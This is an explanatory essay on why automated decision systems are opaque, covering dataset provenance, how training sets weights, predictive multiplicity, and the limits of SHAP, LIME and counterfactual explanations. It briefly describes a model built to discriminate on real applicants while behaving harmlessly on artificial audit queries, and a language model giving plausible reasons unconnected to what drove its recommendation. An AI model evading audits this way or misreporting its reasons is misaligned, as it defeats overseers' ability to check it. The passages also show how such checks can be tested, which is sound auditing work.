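Gibson and colleagues chose datasets that already looked doubtful, so their audit does not show how common the problem is. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, 2026) looked for a different gap in provenance on a much larger scale. They traced 124,278 chains from a dataset, through a model trained on it, to an application that used the model. They checked 1,015 datasets in these chains that were labelled as open to almost unrestricted reuse. Only 3.5% included the full licence text, which these licences require.

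Basic information about a dataset is easily lost when others reuse it. Among models trained on datasets with complete licence documents, only about 28% kept the dataset's copyright notice. Among applications that used models with complete documents, fewer than 6% kept the notice. A missing licence does not make data inaccurate, and a developer may know the origin of a dataset without keeping the notice.

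### What documentation can repair

Researchers have proposed standard forms, often called datasheets, on which the makers of a dataset record what it contains, how they collected it and what it is for. A datasheet would have prevented the mistake about fraud in the two districts if it had included the investigation rates and explained how each district chose whom to investigate.

A form can also record choices that a column heading does not show. Ratti points out that a "representative" dataset may reflect the population's social or ethnic make-up or some technical characteristic, and that these two aims can require different data. Adding records from an underserved area may make a medical dataset more representative but introduce many gaps, because the records are poor. People make these choices, so they can write down what they chose and why.

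The form has to be truthful, though, and a Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the site relies on users to report where their data came from. The form also has to exist from the start, because tracing a model's output to its sources afterwards works less well. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on language models, contrasts systems that keep an exact link between an answer and its source with methods that have to infer the link. Inference may fail when the source is proprietary, even if the model has learned its contents.

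There is also little evidence about how well such forms work in practice. Kim and colleagues cite a review of tools for responsible AI, a category that includes datasheets. About two-thirds of the tools in the review came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

Even a complete and accurate form would not have exposed the racial gap in the hospital algorithm. It would have correctly listed total medical cost as the target. To find the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues had to compare the scores with patients' health. Other researchers cannot repeat that comparison on the original records. According to a form completed for the study under REFORMS, a reporting checklist for research that uses machine learning, the records contain private health information and the team released a synthetic dataset in their place. Readers can run the code on the synthetic data, but they have to trust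 the researchers' findings about the real patients.

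## Why a trained model is hard to read

Even if an agency documented every record it used, nobody could predict the finished model by reading the data. Training turns the data into a model through a long series of small numerical adjustments, and no person chooses any of them.

### How training produces a function

A model with a single parameter can show the calculation. It predicts by multiplying an input x by a weight w. In one past case, x was 2 and the label y was 3. Training starts from an arbitrary weight, say 0.5, so the first prediction is 1. A loss function then measures how wrong this is, commonly by squaring the error, which gives (3 − 1)² = 4.

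Next, the training algorithm calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if the weight increased slightly. For this model it is −2x(y − wx), or −8. The minus sign means that a larger weight would reduce the loss. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the general rule for updating a weight, which in words is:

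new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Developers choose the learning rate, which controls the size of the steps. If it is 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. The prediction rises to 2.6 and the loss falls to 0.16. A second step takes the weight to 1.46 and the loss below 0.01.

A neural network learns in the same way but may have millions of weights. It consists of small calculations called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through an activation function, which lets the network represent relations more complicated than a straight line. The gradient has one entry for every weight, and each entry can depend on the current values of all the other weights. The algorithm repeats the update over many cases. Developers then test the network on cases they kept out of training, and if it does badly, they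 change the settings and train it again.

People choose the data, the arrangement of the neurons, the loss function and the method of drawing random starting weights. But nobody decides that the weight between two particular neurons should be 0.37. That value is the result of many updates during training. There is therefore nobody to ask why the weight is 0.37, as an official could ask the author of a benefit rule why its limit is six months.

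### Learning opacity and prediction opacity

Learning opacity means not knowing why training on certain data produced this particular model, while prediction opacity means not knowing why a trained model gives a particular output for a given input. Philosophers have used several names for this distinction. Doboszewski and Elder mention Søgaard's "training-opacity" and "inference-opacity", and Boge's distinction between how a network learns and what it learns. Stein and Raidl use "learning opacity" more broadly, for any failure to understand how the weights change during training.

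A model can have learning opacity without prediction opacity, meaning that people can follow how it reaches a prediction but not why training produced that model. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, looked for alternatives to RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether people will reoffend. They found 78 scoring systems that each add up whole-number points for factors such as a prisoner's level of education. Anyone with the list of points could work out a score and see what raised it. But the search started from ten random seeds, numbers that fix a program's random choices, and no one could tell from the points why a given seed led to one system rather than another.

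### Does complexity explain learning opacity?

Stein and Raidl argue that training is a complex system, like the weather or an animal population. They attribute learning opacity to training's sensitivity to the initial weights and the training data, and to feedback during training.

They illustrate sensitivity with a simple formula from population biology, 4x(1 − x), applied repeatedly to its own result. After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.53, while 0.52 gives almost 1. For neural networks, they cite experiments from 2010 and 2015 in which researchers changed the distribution used to draw the starting weights. This altered the test error by up to 12% in one case and determined whether training succeeded in another. These results show that the method of choosing starting weights matters, but not that two nearly identical sets of weights lead to different networks, as the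 formula would suggest.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how sensitive training is to small changes in a network's weights. They copied a network partway through training, altered one copy slightly, and continued training both with all other randomness removed. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the copies settle on separate solutions. The effect faded quickly as training went on, and networks that had already been trained on another task were far more stable. Unlike a chaotic system, the copies did not drift apart exponentially. Sensitivity to initial weights is therefore well supported for networks trained from scratch, but it matters less to an organisation that adapts a ready-made model. However, more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable.

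Stein and Raidl accept that researchers with the code, data and settings have a complete description of the training process. But these researchers lack "pragmatic understanding", the ability to foresee the general character of the result without doing the calculation.

The update rule creates feedback. Each weight's update depends on the gradient, which depends on all the weights, and every update changes them again. Whether this feedback causes learning opacity is less clear. Stein and Raidl say only that it "might be" a reason why researchers have struggled to analyse training mathematically. An ordinary linear regression trained step by step has the same kind of feedback, yet a single formula gives its final weights. So feedback alone can't explain the opacity, and the nonlinear activation functions presumably account for much of the difficulty.

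Stein and Raidl add that without a good theory, researchers have to rely on experiments, some of which others cannot replicate. But some of the faults Stein and Raidl list, such as designing experiments to favour a desired result, come from research practice and could occur with a simple model too.

A network must be sensitive to its training data to learn anything, but people cannot always foresee how a change in the data will affect it. In an experiment cited by Stein and Raidl, Koh and Liang altered one training image so slightly that nobody could see the difference, and the network's predictions changed for 16 of 30 test images. This is good evidence that inspecting data may not reveal what a network will learn from them. Because the change was deliberately designed, however, the experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary data have such effects. Stein and Raidl also ask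 whether this sensitivity prevents researchers from finding explanations that hold across many datasets, but they leave the question open because they know of no studies that have tested it.

They conclude that learning opacity does not come from a lack of access or from "cognitive limitation", and that some of it may be irreducible. Their argument supports the claim about access better than the one about cognition. If learning opacity arises because people cannot foresee a result without calculating it, then it comes at least partly from limits on what people can understand.

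### When the data fit more than one model

Suppose a benefits agency wants to flag claims where the claimant's account of their work does not match their employer's records. Let x1 be the share of the year the claimant reported working and x2 the share the employer recorded. In every past case, each share was either 0 or 1. The label is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match.

Two small networks could learn this task. Both use ReLU(z) = max(0, z), a common activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0.

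- Network A: ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- Network B: ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

| Reported share (x1) | Recorded share (x2) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 |

Both networks give the right answer for every kind of past case. Their loss is zero, so the gradient is zero and training would stop at either one. They have the same arrangement of neurons, so the starting weights could determine which one the agency gets.

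The last row is a new claimant who worked for half the year and reported it. Network A flags her and Network B does not. Network B calculates the difference between the two shares, while Network A uses only their total, which is 1 whenever one share is 1 and the other is 0. A caseworker would choose B immediately, but only because she knows what the inputs mean. Even a million more past cases would not show which network is right if every share in them were 0 or 1, and neither would a test on held-back cases of the same kind. One labelled half-year case would rule out A, but other functions would fit all five rows and give different outputs for other inputs.

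Predictive multiplicity means that models with similar overall accuracy give different predictions for the same person. Suppose two models each make the right yes-or-no prediction for 90 people out of 100. They may be wrong about the same ten people and agree about everyone, or they may have no errors in common and disagree about 20 people. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* that whenever a model makes errors, another could make the same number of errors about other people. Researchers call the set of models that perform within a small margin of the best one the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime.

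Two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that gave identical predictions for everyone in a dataset, although one relied on gender and the other on variables such as income and tax history. An auditor who compared only these predictions would have found no difference between the models.

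### How often equally accurate models disagree

Recent measurements of disagreement range from about 1% of cases to nearly three-quarters, partly because researchers count different things.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained networks to classify medical images. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. At least one copy disagreed with the others on 1.2% of blood cell images for one design and on 50% of breast ultrasound images for another. Networks were about 99% accurate on blood cells and less than 90% on breast ultrasound, so there was more room for disagreement on the ultrasound images.

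Almost all the copies were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, but that does not prove they were equally good. In one ultrasound group, accuracy varied by up to 16%, and the test could not rule out chance as the cause. Agreement among the networks does not prove that a prediction is correct either, since all 50 sometimes made the same mistake.

Singh and Castillo compared their 78 scoring systems on 1,881 people released from Catalan prisons in 2019. Two systems picked at random gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time, but about 30% of people received a conflicting prediction from at least one of the 78. Most of these people were close to the threshold between the two predictions. The systems usually agreed even though they gave very different numbers of points to the same factors. One reason may be that Singh and Castillo had already required every system to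 meet conditions on fairness and on how each factor could affect the score, which left fewer ways to disagree.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier research finding that models disagreed more near decision thresholds and that this disagreement disproportionately affected people from minority groups.

The highest figure comes from university admissions. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models to predict who would be admitted to a selective US university, one trained on a single year of applications and the other on two. The models were similarly accurate, but they put 73.2% of 19,545 applicants in different deciles, or tenths of the ranking. Many of these differences were small, but about a fifth of all applicants had scores three or more deciles apart.

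Lee and colleagues then randomly chose which of the two scores admissions officers saw. Showing the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The results are also consistent with a rise of up to about one point, which would matter to applicants with differing scores because only about 4% of them got in. The officers also read the whole application and had no cut-off score to apply. Where a score triggers a decision automatically, the choice of model would determine the outcome for anyone the models disagree about.

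An organisation can respond to disagreement between systems without knowing its cause. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 systems produces. Among people who did not return to prison, this method wrongly classed 27.8% as likely to return, compared with 43% for the single models with which the search began. But it missed 31.1% of those who did return, up from 17%.

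Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that developers retrain a model several times, measure how much the versions' outputs for each person differ, and report this to the organisation using the system. They argue that the EU's AI Act supports this because it will require providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. No court has yet tested this interpretation.

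### Features without names

Someone who has chosen one model may still face what Mann and colleagues call foreign representation. One form is distributed representation, in which a network spreads a piece of information over many neurons and each neuron contributes to many pieces of information.

Suppose a credit model computes two internal values, income plus debt and income minus debt. For a person with an income of 3 and a debt of 1, the values are 4 and 2. For a person with an income of 1 and a debt of 3, they are 4 and −2. The first value is the same for both people, so an analyst can't work out income or debt from it alone. But adding the two values and halving the result gives each person's income. In a large network, the right combination may involve hundreds of values, and an analyst would not know in advance what to look for. Researchers who reverse-engineer networks try to find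 such combinations.

A model's internal values may also match no familiar concept. Network B's two internal values have plain meanings. One is how much the claimant's report exceeds the employer's record, and the other is how much the record exceeds the report. One of Network A's internal values is how much the two shares together exceed a full year. A caseworker can calculate this, but it corresponds to nothing she would normally want to know about a claim.

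Image networks build features like this on a much larger scale. Ratti contrasts them with an older method in psychiatry, in which a specialist chooses meaningful measurements from a brain scan, such as the thickness of the cortex. A network can instead learn its own filters. Each filter multiplies the pixels in a small region by a set of weights and adds the products, and later layers combine the results. Because training sets these weights, the resulting features may not reflect anything psychiatrists consider relevant.

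Humphreys concluded from such cases that machine learning could push scientists out of the centre of science, because the computer, not the scientist, constructs the details of the representation. Ratti thinks this is too pessimistic because scientists keep control of other important parts of the process.

### When the missing evidence is about the world

Reading a model completely would not remove the link opacity that Facchini and Termine describe. The philosopher Emily Sullivan traces a similar problem to link uncertainty, a lack of evidence for the connection between a model and the phenomenon it is supposed to represent. On her account, this lack of evidence may limit what people can understand from a model more than its internal complexity does. Doboszewski and Elder describe her related distinction between external opacity, which concerns how the model relates to the world, and internal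 opacity, which concerns how it works.

Network B has no internal opacity, because anyone who can subtract can follow its calculation. It detects mismatches perfectly. But an agency that treats a mismatch as a sign of fraud needs evidence from outside the network that mismatches usually come from dishonest claimants and not from employers who file their records late.

The version of RisCanvi in use is a logistic regression, so an expert with access could read its weights. But when Singh and Castillo compared its predictions with what happened to people released in 2019, they found that it had missed 84.3% of those who later returned to prison for a new offence. Finding this out required following people for five years and applying complicated legal rules to decide who counted as having reoffended.

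Doboszewski and Elder reach a similar conclusion about images of black holes. They worry more about the simulations of hot plasma that some machine-learning methods depend on than about the opacity of the methods themselves, because researchers do not fully understand why the simulations succeed or fail for the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. They would trust opaque methods only where other methods can check the results independently.

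A model's internal workings still matter under Sullivan's argument. Doctors have good evidence that the appearance of tissue is related to cancer, but that evidence supports a network only if the network relies on the tissue. If it relies on non-medical information in the image, as in Ratti's cancer example, the evidence concerns the wrong link. To know which link to test, someone first has to find out which parts of the image affect the output, for instance with methods that estimate each input's contribution.

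## What explanation methods show and where they mislead

Some explanation methods estimate how much each input contributed to an output. These explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method generates them after the model is trained. They mainly address prediction opacity, because they describe how a finished model behaves, not why training produced it. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the output. Even a faithful explanation can mislead someone who takes it to answer a different question.

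### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in one output. A widely used version, SHAP, relies on Shapley values, which come from game theory. The analyst supplies the model, one person's data and a reference population to compare her with. The method then works out how much the average output changes when it adds each input to the ones it already knows. The attribution to input i is:

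φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the average output when the inputs in S keep this person's values and the rest vary as they do in the reference population. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in the average output when i joins S. With 20 inputs there are about half a million such sets, so software usually approximates the sum.

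Suppose a lender's model outputs 1 (approval) for applicants who have both a job (x1 = 1) and savings (x2 = 1), and 0 (refusal) for everyone else. One applicant has both. In the reference population, half the people have a job and a fifth have savings, and the two are independent.

| | A fifth have savings | Half have savings |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, nothing known | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Average output, job known | 0.2 | 0.5 |
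| Average output, savings known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution to job | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| Attribution to savings | 0.6 | 0.375 |

In the first column, learning about the job first raises the average from 0.1 to 0.2, a gain of 0.1. Learning about it after the savings raises the average from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. The mean gain is 0.3. For savings, the gains are 0.4 and 0.8, and the mean is 0.6.

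The second column compares the same applicant with a population in which half the people have savings. The attributions are now equal, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. Someone who saw only the first column might conclude that savings mattered twice as much as the job, but the model would have refused her if she had lacked either one. Savings have the larger attribution in the first column because fewer people in that population have savings than jobs. If everyone in the population had a job, the job's attribution would be zero, even though the model would still refuse her without it.

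The attributions always add up to the difference between this person's output and the population's average, which is 0.9 in the first column. Each attribution is therefore a share of the person's difference from a particular group. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the reference used for comparison among five choices that can determine an attribution, and propose that researchers report these choices with the results.

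Explanation methods also differ in how they treat correlated inputs. Suppose a different model checks only whether applicants have a job. Half the population has both a job and savings, and the other half has neither. For an applicant with both, one version of SHAP varies savings independently of employment and gives the job 0.5 and savings 0. Another version averages the model's output over people who share the known values. Since everyone with savings also has a job, it gives each input 0.25, so savings get half the credit even though the model never uses them.

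The version that varies inputs independently avoids this by running the model on people who don't exist, such as employed applicants without savings. However, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit-risk models, notes that an adversary can exploit such unrealistic queries to fool explanation methods. For example, a firm could build a model that discriminates when it scores real applicants but follows a harmless rule whenever the data look artificial.

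### Local surrogate models

A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complicated one around a single case. The best-known method is LIME, which *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes as fitting a linear model or a decision tree to data points similar to the case. The analyst supplies access to the complicated model, the case and a rule for generating similar cases. LIME runs the complicated model on the generated cases and fits the simple model to the outputs. A linear surrogate gives a weight for each input.

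The rule for generating similar cases can determine the result. Network A, the flawed network that flagged a half-year worker for benefit fraud, adds the share of the year a claimant reported working to the share the employer recorded. Its output rises until the total reaches 1, then falls. Suppose a claimant reported a quarter of the year and the employer recorded half. If the generated cases change each share by at most 0.1, the total stays below 1 and the surrogate gives both shares a weight of 1, so an analyst would conclude that both raise the output. If the cases instead cover every possible pair of shares and all count equally, the rise and fall cancel out and both weights are 0, so the analyst would conclude that neither share has any effect.

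The second surrogate would predict the network's outputs badly on fresh cases, so a surrogate should come with a measure of fit. LIME also generates its cases at random, so its explanations can change from one run to the next, as *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* points out. Generating more cases reduces that variation but does not determine how wide the neighbourhood should be.

### Counterfactual explanations

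A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that would have had a different result, such as the same applicant with €2,000 more in savings. The analyst supplies the model, the case and a way to measure the size of a change. The method then searches for the smallest change to the case that would make the model classify it differently.

In the lending example, an applicant with a job but no savings would learn that she would have been approved if she had savings. An applicant with neither would need both, so a search that changed one input at a time would find nothing. These answers do not depend on a reference population, but they do depend on how someone chooses to measure change, for instance whether €1,000 more income is a smaller change than one fewer missed payment.

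*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes strong counterfactuals from weak ones. A strong counterfactual is the nearest case with a different result, so no smaller change would have altered the decision. In practice, algorithms search locally and return a weak counterfactual, a nearby case with a different result that may not be the nearest. An applicant told that she needed €2,000 more might therefore have needed only €500 more.

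Counterfactuals come close to what the CJEU thought might help CK, but they don't reduce link opacity. The applicant who borrows €2,000 to top up her savings may meet the model's criteria for approval without becoming any more likely to repay.

### Why methods disagree

Analysts often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explained models, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One model was a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk categories from seven facts about a defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of those facts were negatively correlated for some defendants.

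The methods generally disagreed more when there were more inputs. When ranking the top 11 words in news articles, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they ranked large regions (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), but two other methods that ranked individual pixels showed almost no agreement (0.001).

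Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Suppose a score is 10a + b, and a person has a = 0.1 and b = 5. A method that reports how fast the score changes with each input gives 10 for a and 1 for b. A method that reports how much each input adds to the score, compared with an input of zero, gives 1 for a and 5 for b. The two methods rank the inputs in opposite order, and both are correct. Krishna and colleagues found a similar split on the COMPAS data. Two methods based on rates of change agreed with each other, as did two based on contributions, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. Even so, most of the practitioners they studied chose between conflicting explanations by personal rules of thumb or did not know how to choose.

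A single method can also rank variables differently when developers retrain the model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest variables kept similar positions, but those in the middle often moved. A lender that has to name the main reasons for a refusal might therefore give different ones after retraining if any came from near the middle of the ranking.

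Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that some of this instability is unavoidable. They show that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of the inputs' overall importance can at once match the model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order. The proof assumes that there are equally good models that rank two inputs in opposite orders, so any fixed ranking of the two must contradict one of the models. The paper also reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

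A computer program has checked the proof, but this does not show whether a given lender's data satisfy the assumption. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, so the survey needs replication. The researchers recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and reporting inputs as tied when the average cannot separate them. This is reasonable for describing which inputs matter in a dataset, but less suitable for explaining a refusal, because only one of those models made the decision.

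### What the impossibility results rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attribution can show how a model responds to small changes in an input. A bank, for example, might want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score. Their main theorem concerns methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both. Completeness here means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output. (Caraker and colleagues use the word for a ranking that includes every input.) Linearity means that if a model adds up separate effects, each input must receive the attribution it would get on its own.

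Even in a model with one input, an attribution that satisfies completeness does not show whether raising that input would raise or lower the score. Completeness here requires the attribution to equal the model's output minus its average output. Suppose two models use only income, both give an applicant a score of 0.6, and both have an average score of 0.4 in the reference population. The attribution to income is 0.2 in each. But near this applicant's income, the score could rise with income in the first model and fall in the second, as long as differences elsewhere keep the averages equal.

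The theorem extends this to many inputs. If a user relies only on such an attribution to choose between two possible behaviours near a case, no method of choosing is guaranteed to beat random guessing. This holds under two conditions:

- The input must be continuous, or at least take more than a few values, and the reference population must include values outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The possible models must be varied enough to include functions made of joined straight pieces, as neural networks of moderate size are.

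The theorem therefore doesn't cover the lending example with two yes-or-no inputs. It also doesn't cover linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. And because it concerns the worst case, real models might be easier to explain.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether explanation methods can show how a model's output responds to changes in a single input. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They took 20 cases from each and varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then checked the methods against the results on whether raising the input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables, but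 none did well on images.

The suggested alternative is to test the model directly by changing the input and running the model again. In one example, an auditor wants to know whether a watermark covering ten pixels affects a model's output. About 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the output cannot change faster than a known rate. That is practical for an auditor with unrestricted access to the model, but not for an applicant who receives one decision.

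Günther and colleagues reach a broader negative conclusion. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could be, beyond what the prediction already revealed. The narrowing must reduce the complexity of the set of possible models, measured by how well that set can fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP explanations are not informative about decision trees in general, and counterfactuals are not informative about differentiable functions (roughly, smooth ones). Both become informative under stronger assumptions, such as that the tree is shallow or that the function cannot change abruptly. A developer could also make an explanation informative by showing that it holds throughout a region around the case, not only at one point.

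Their standard suits an auditor, who wants to learn about the whole model, but it is too strict for a single applicant. If she is correctly told that €2,000 more in savings would have got her approved, that is useful to her even if it reveals almost nothing about how the model treats anyone else.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, make a similar argument for judging methods by the questions they answer. (Bordt and von Luxburg also co-authored the negative results on informativeness.) The paper compares an explanation to a statistic such as the mean, which summarises a large dataset and is useful only to someone who knows what it measures. A counterfactual answers the clear question of what would have to change to get a different prediction. Attribution methods are meant to show which inputs are "important", but their results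 differ so much that they cannot all be measuring the same thing.

People should measure a property such as fairness directly when they can. An attribution of zero to ethnicity does not show that a lender's model is fair, because the model may use postcode as a proxy. Comparing approval and error rates between ethnic groups would be a better test. If the rates differ, an attribution might help a developer work out why.

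### When a language model states its reasons

Language models can turn any of these results into fluent prose. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), a paper on credit risk, distinguishes between using a language model as a translator, which puts existing attributions into words, and as an autonomous explainer, which produces the explanation itself. A translator can introduce errors of its own, but a reviewer can check its text against the original numbers. With an autonomous explainer, the reviewer has nothing to check the text against unless someone also runs another method.

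The same paper cites one such comparison for autonomous explainers. In work on disease prevention by Mohanty and colleagues (2025), language models that had seen a few worked examples produced attribution patterns similar to those of standard methods. The models can therefore imitate an attribution method, but their explanations may still be unfaithful, since the standard methods may themselves mislead.

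The problem is different when the language model also makes the recommendation. Suppose an official asks one whether to investigate a benefit claim, and it says yes, adding that the claimant's reported hours look inconsistent. The model produced that reason as it produces any other text, by predicting likely words. The reason may describe what led to the recommendation, or it may only be the kind that usually accompanies one. In Günther and colleagues' terms, a plausible reason that someone invents without looking at the model is trivial, because it would fit any model that gave the same answer.

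An agency could test whether a system's stated reasons are complete by changing one fact and running the case again. Suppose it changes only the claimant's nationality in 200 files, and 30 recommendations change, but none of the stated reasons mentions nationality. Language models can give different answers to an identical request, so the agency should also rerun the unaltered files. If 10 recommendations change in that rerun, chance probably accounts for about 10 of the 30. The other 20 or so would be evidence that the stated reasons leave out something that affected the result.

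If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the agency can also change a step in that text and let the model continue. If the recommendation stays the same however the step is changed, it probably did not depend on that step. Passing both tests would not prove that the reasoning is complete, because the tests cover only the facts and steps that someone thought to change.

A reason can also be faithful but useless. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, describe a bank that tells a customer it refused her loan because the algorithm returned a "no". This is true, but she learns nothing about how the bank decided. They argue that an explanation must be relevant to the purpose of the question and enable the person to act in a more informed way. They also allow it to be only approximately true. An approximation is acceptable in a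 first conversation with a customer but riskier in an appeal, where the details left out may be the ones in dispute.

### Which stage each method can serve

These methods become useful once developers have a candidate model to examine, but none of them can explain choices people made before then. An attribution for the hospital algorithm might have correctly shown which insurance claims raised a patient's score without revealing that cost was a poor proxy for illness.

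| Kind of explanation | Lifecycle stage | What it can do there | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Training and evaluation | Suggest which inputs to test directly, such as a watermark on a scan | A stated reference population and a stated treatment of correlated inputs |
| Local surrogate | Training and evaluation | Help developers investigate a puzzling output | A measure of how well it fits nearby cases |
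| Counterfactual | Use | Tell a decision subject which different data would have changed the result | Realistic changes, and the version of the model that made the decision |
| Repeated queries | Evaluation, procurement and updating | Show whether a particular input affects the output | Permission and time to run the model often |
| A language model's stated reasons | Use | Give a caseworker claims to check against the file | Access to the original evidence |

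A buyer that accepts only the supplier's explanations at procurement has to trust that the supplier chose the method and the reference population fairly. The buyer could check the explanations if the contract let it run the model on its own cases.

An agency can compare explanations from the old and new versions of a system only if it keeps the reference population fixed. In the lending example, replacing an old population with a current one lowered the attribution to savings from 0.6 to 0.375, even though the model did not change. To recompute the explanation for an old decision after the system is withdrawn, the agency would need the version of the model that made the decision, the applicant's data as they stood at the time, and the reference population if the method used one.

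## Secrecy and the incentive to withhold

A lender can work out exactly what would have got an applicant approved and still refuse to tell her. This opacity is deliberate. The lender wants to protect its product, reputation or freedom to decide, while the applicant wants to check the decision.

### Three reasons for keeping a system secret

Organisations usually defend secrecy by citing trade secrets, technical difficulty, or the risk that people will game the system, and they may cite more than one of these. New York City officials cited both trade secrecy and gaming as reasons not to tell parents how the city's school admissions lottery works, according to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, an article by the law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg.

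The case for trade secrecy is strongest for a firm that has spent years developing a credit score. If it had to publish the formula, a rival could copy it for almost nothing and charge less. Fewer firms would then invest in better scores, and lenders would make more mistakes about applicants.

The argument for trade secrecy assumes that a firm needs it to recover its costs. Cofone and Strandburg point out that a government that builds its own tool has already paid for it with public money, and that the price of a custom-made tool can include its development cost. The argument is more plausible for tools that a firm sells to many customers. Even then, a trade secret normally loses its value once a competitor takes the product apart or invents the same thing. Decision systems are unusually safe from both because their results are scattered among thousands of people who each see only their own,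 and the firm may be the only one with the data needed to build a similar system. Secrecy can therefore last much longer than the investment justifies.

The fear of gaming is most reasonable when people can easily change what a system measures. A tax authority that published its rules for choosing returns to audit would be telling evaders which figures to avoid. Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky add in *The Algorithm Game* (2019) that gaming wastes time and effort on both sides, as each responds to the other's moves. Uber's drivers, for example, used online forums to coordinate ways of exploiting the company's algorithm, and Uber kept updating it to close the loopholes.

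Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argued that people can game decision systems in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. Their later article lists four conditions that must all hold:

- The system relies on an imperfect proxy for what it is meant to measure.
- The disclosure concerns something people can change.
- Changing it costs them less than they gain.
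- The change improves their result without making them more eligible.

Suppose a charity wants to hire people who are devoted to community service. Applicants can easily fake devotion if the charity looks for a single ten-hour stint of volunteering, but hardly anyone would volunteer ten hours a week for five years just to get the job. The second proxy is harder to game for the same reason that it is more accurate. Some accurate proxies are still easy to game. Visits to a gang's secret hideout may identify its members almost perfectly, until the gang learns that the police are watching and moves.

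An organisation may also be sincere when it cites technical difficulty as its reason for not explaining a decision. A bank that uses a neural network may be right that nobody can state the reasons for a decision in a sentence. Publishing millions of weights would not help an applicant, and a simpler model might wrongly refuse more people. But the bank chose the model, and it could still disclose what it trained the model to predict, which data it used and how often the model is wrong. Cofone and Strandburg are more suspicious of an organisation that hides these things than of one that cannot explain a calculation.

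Strandburg told NYU Law that she and Cofone felt the gaming argument was sometimes "used as an excuse" to avoid debating trade secrecy and how unexplainable algorithms really are.

### Decision-makers as agents of the public

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, who cannot fully observe what the agent does. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and the organisations that design, buy and use decision systems as its agents. Public agencies use powers that the public has delegated to them. Private lenders, employers and landlords pursue their own business, but the law also requires them to serve public aims, such as avoiding discrimination.

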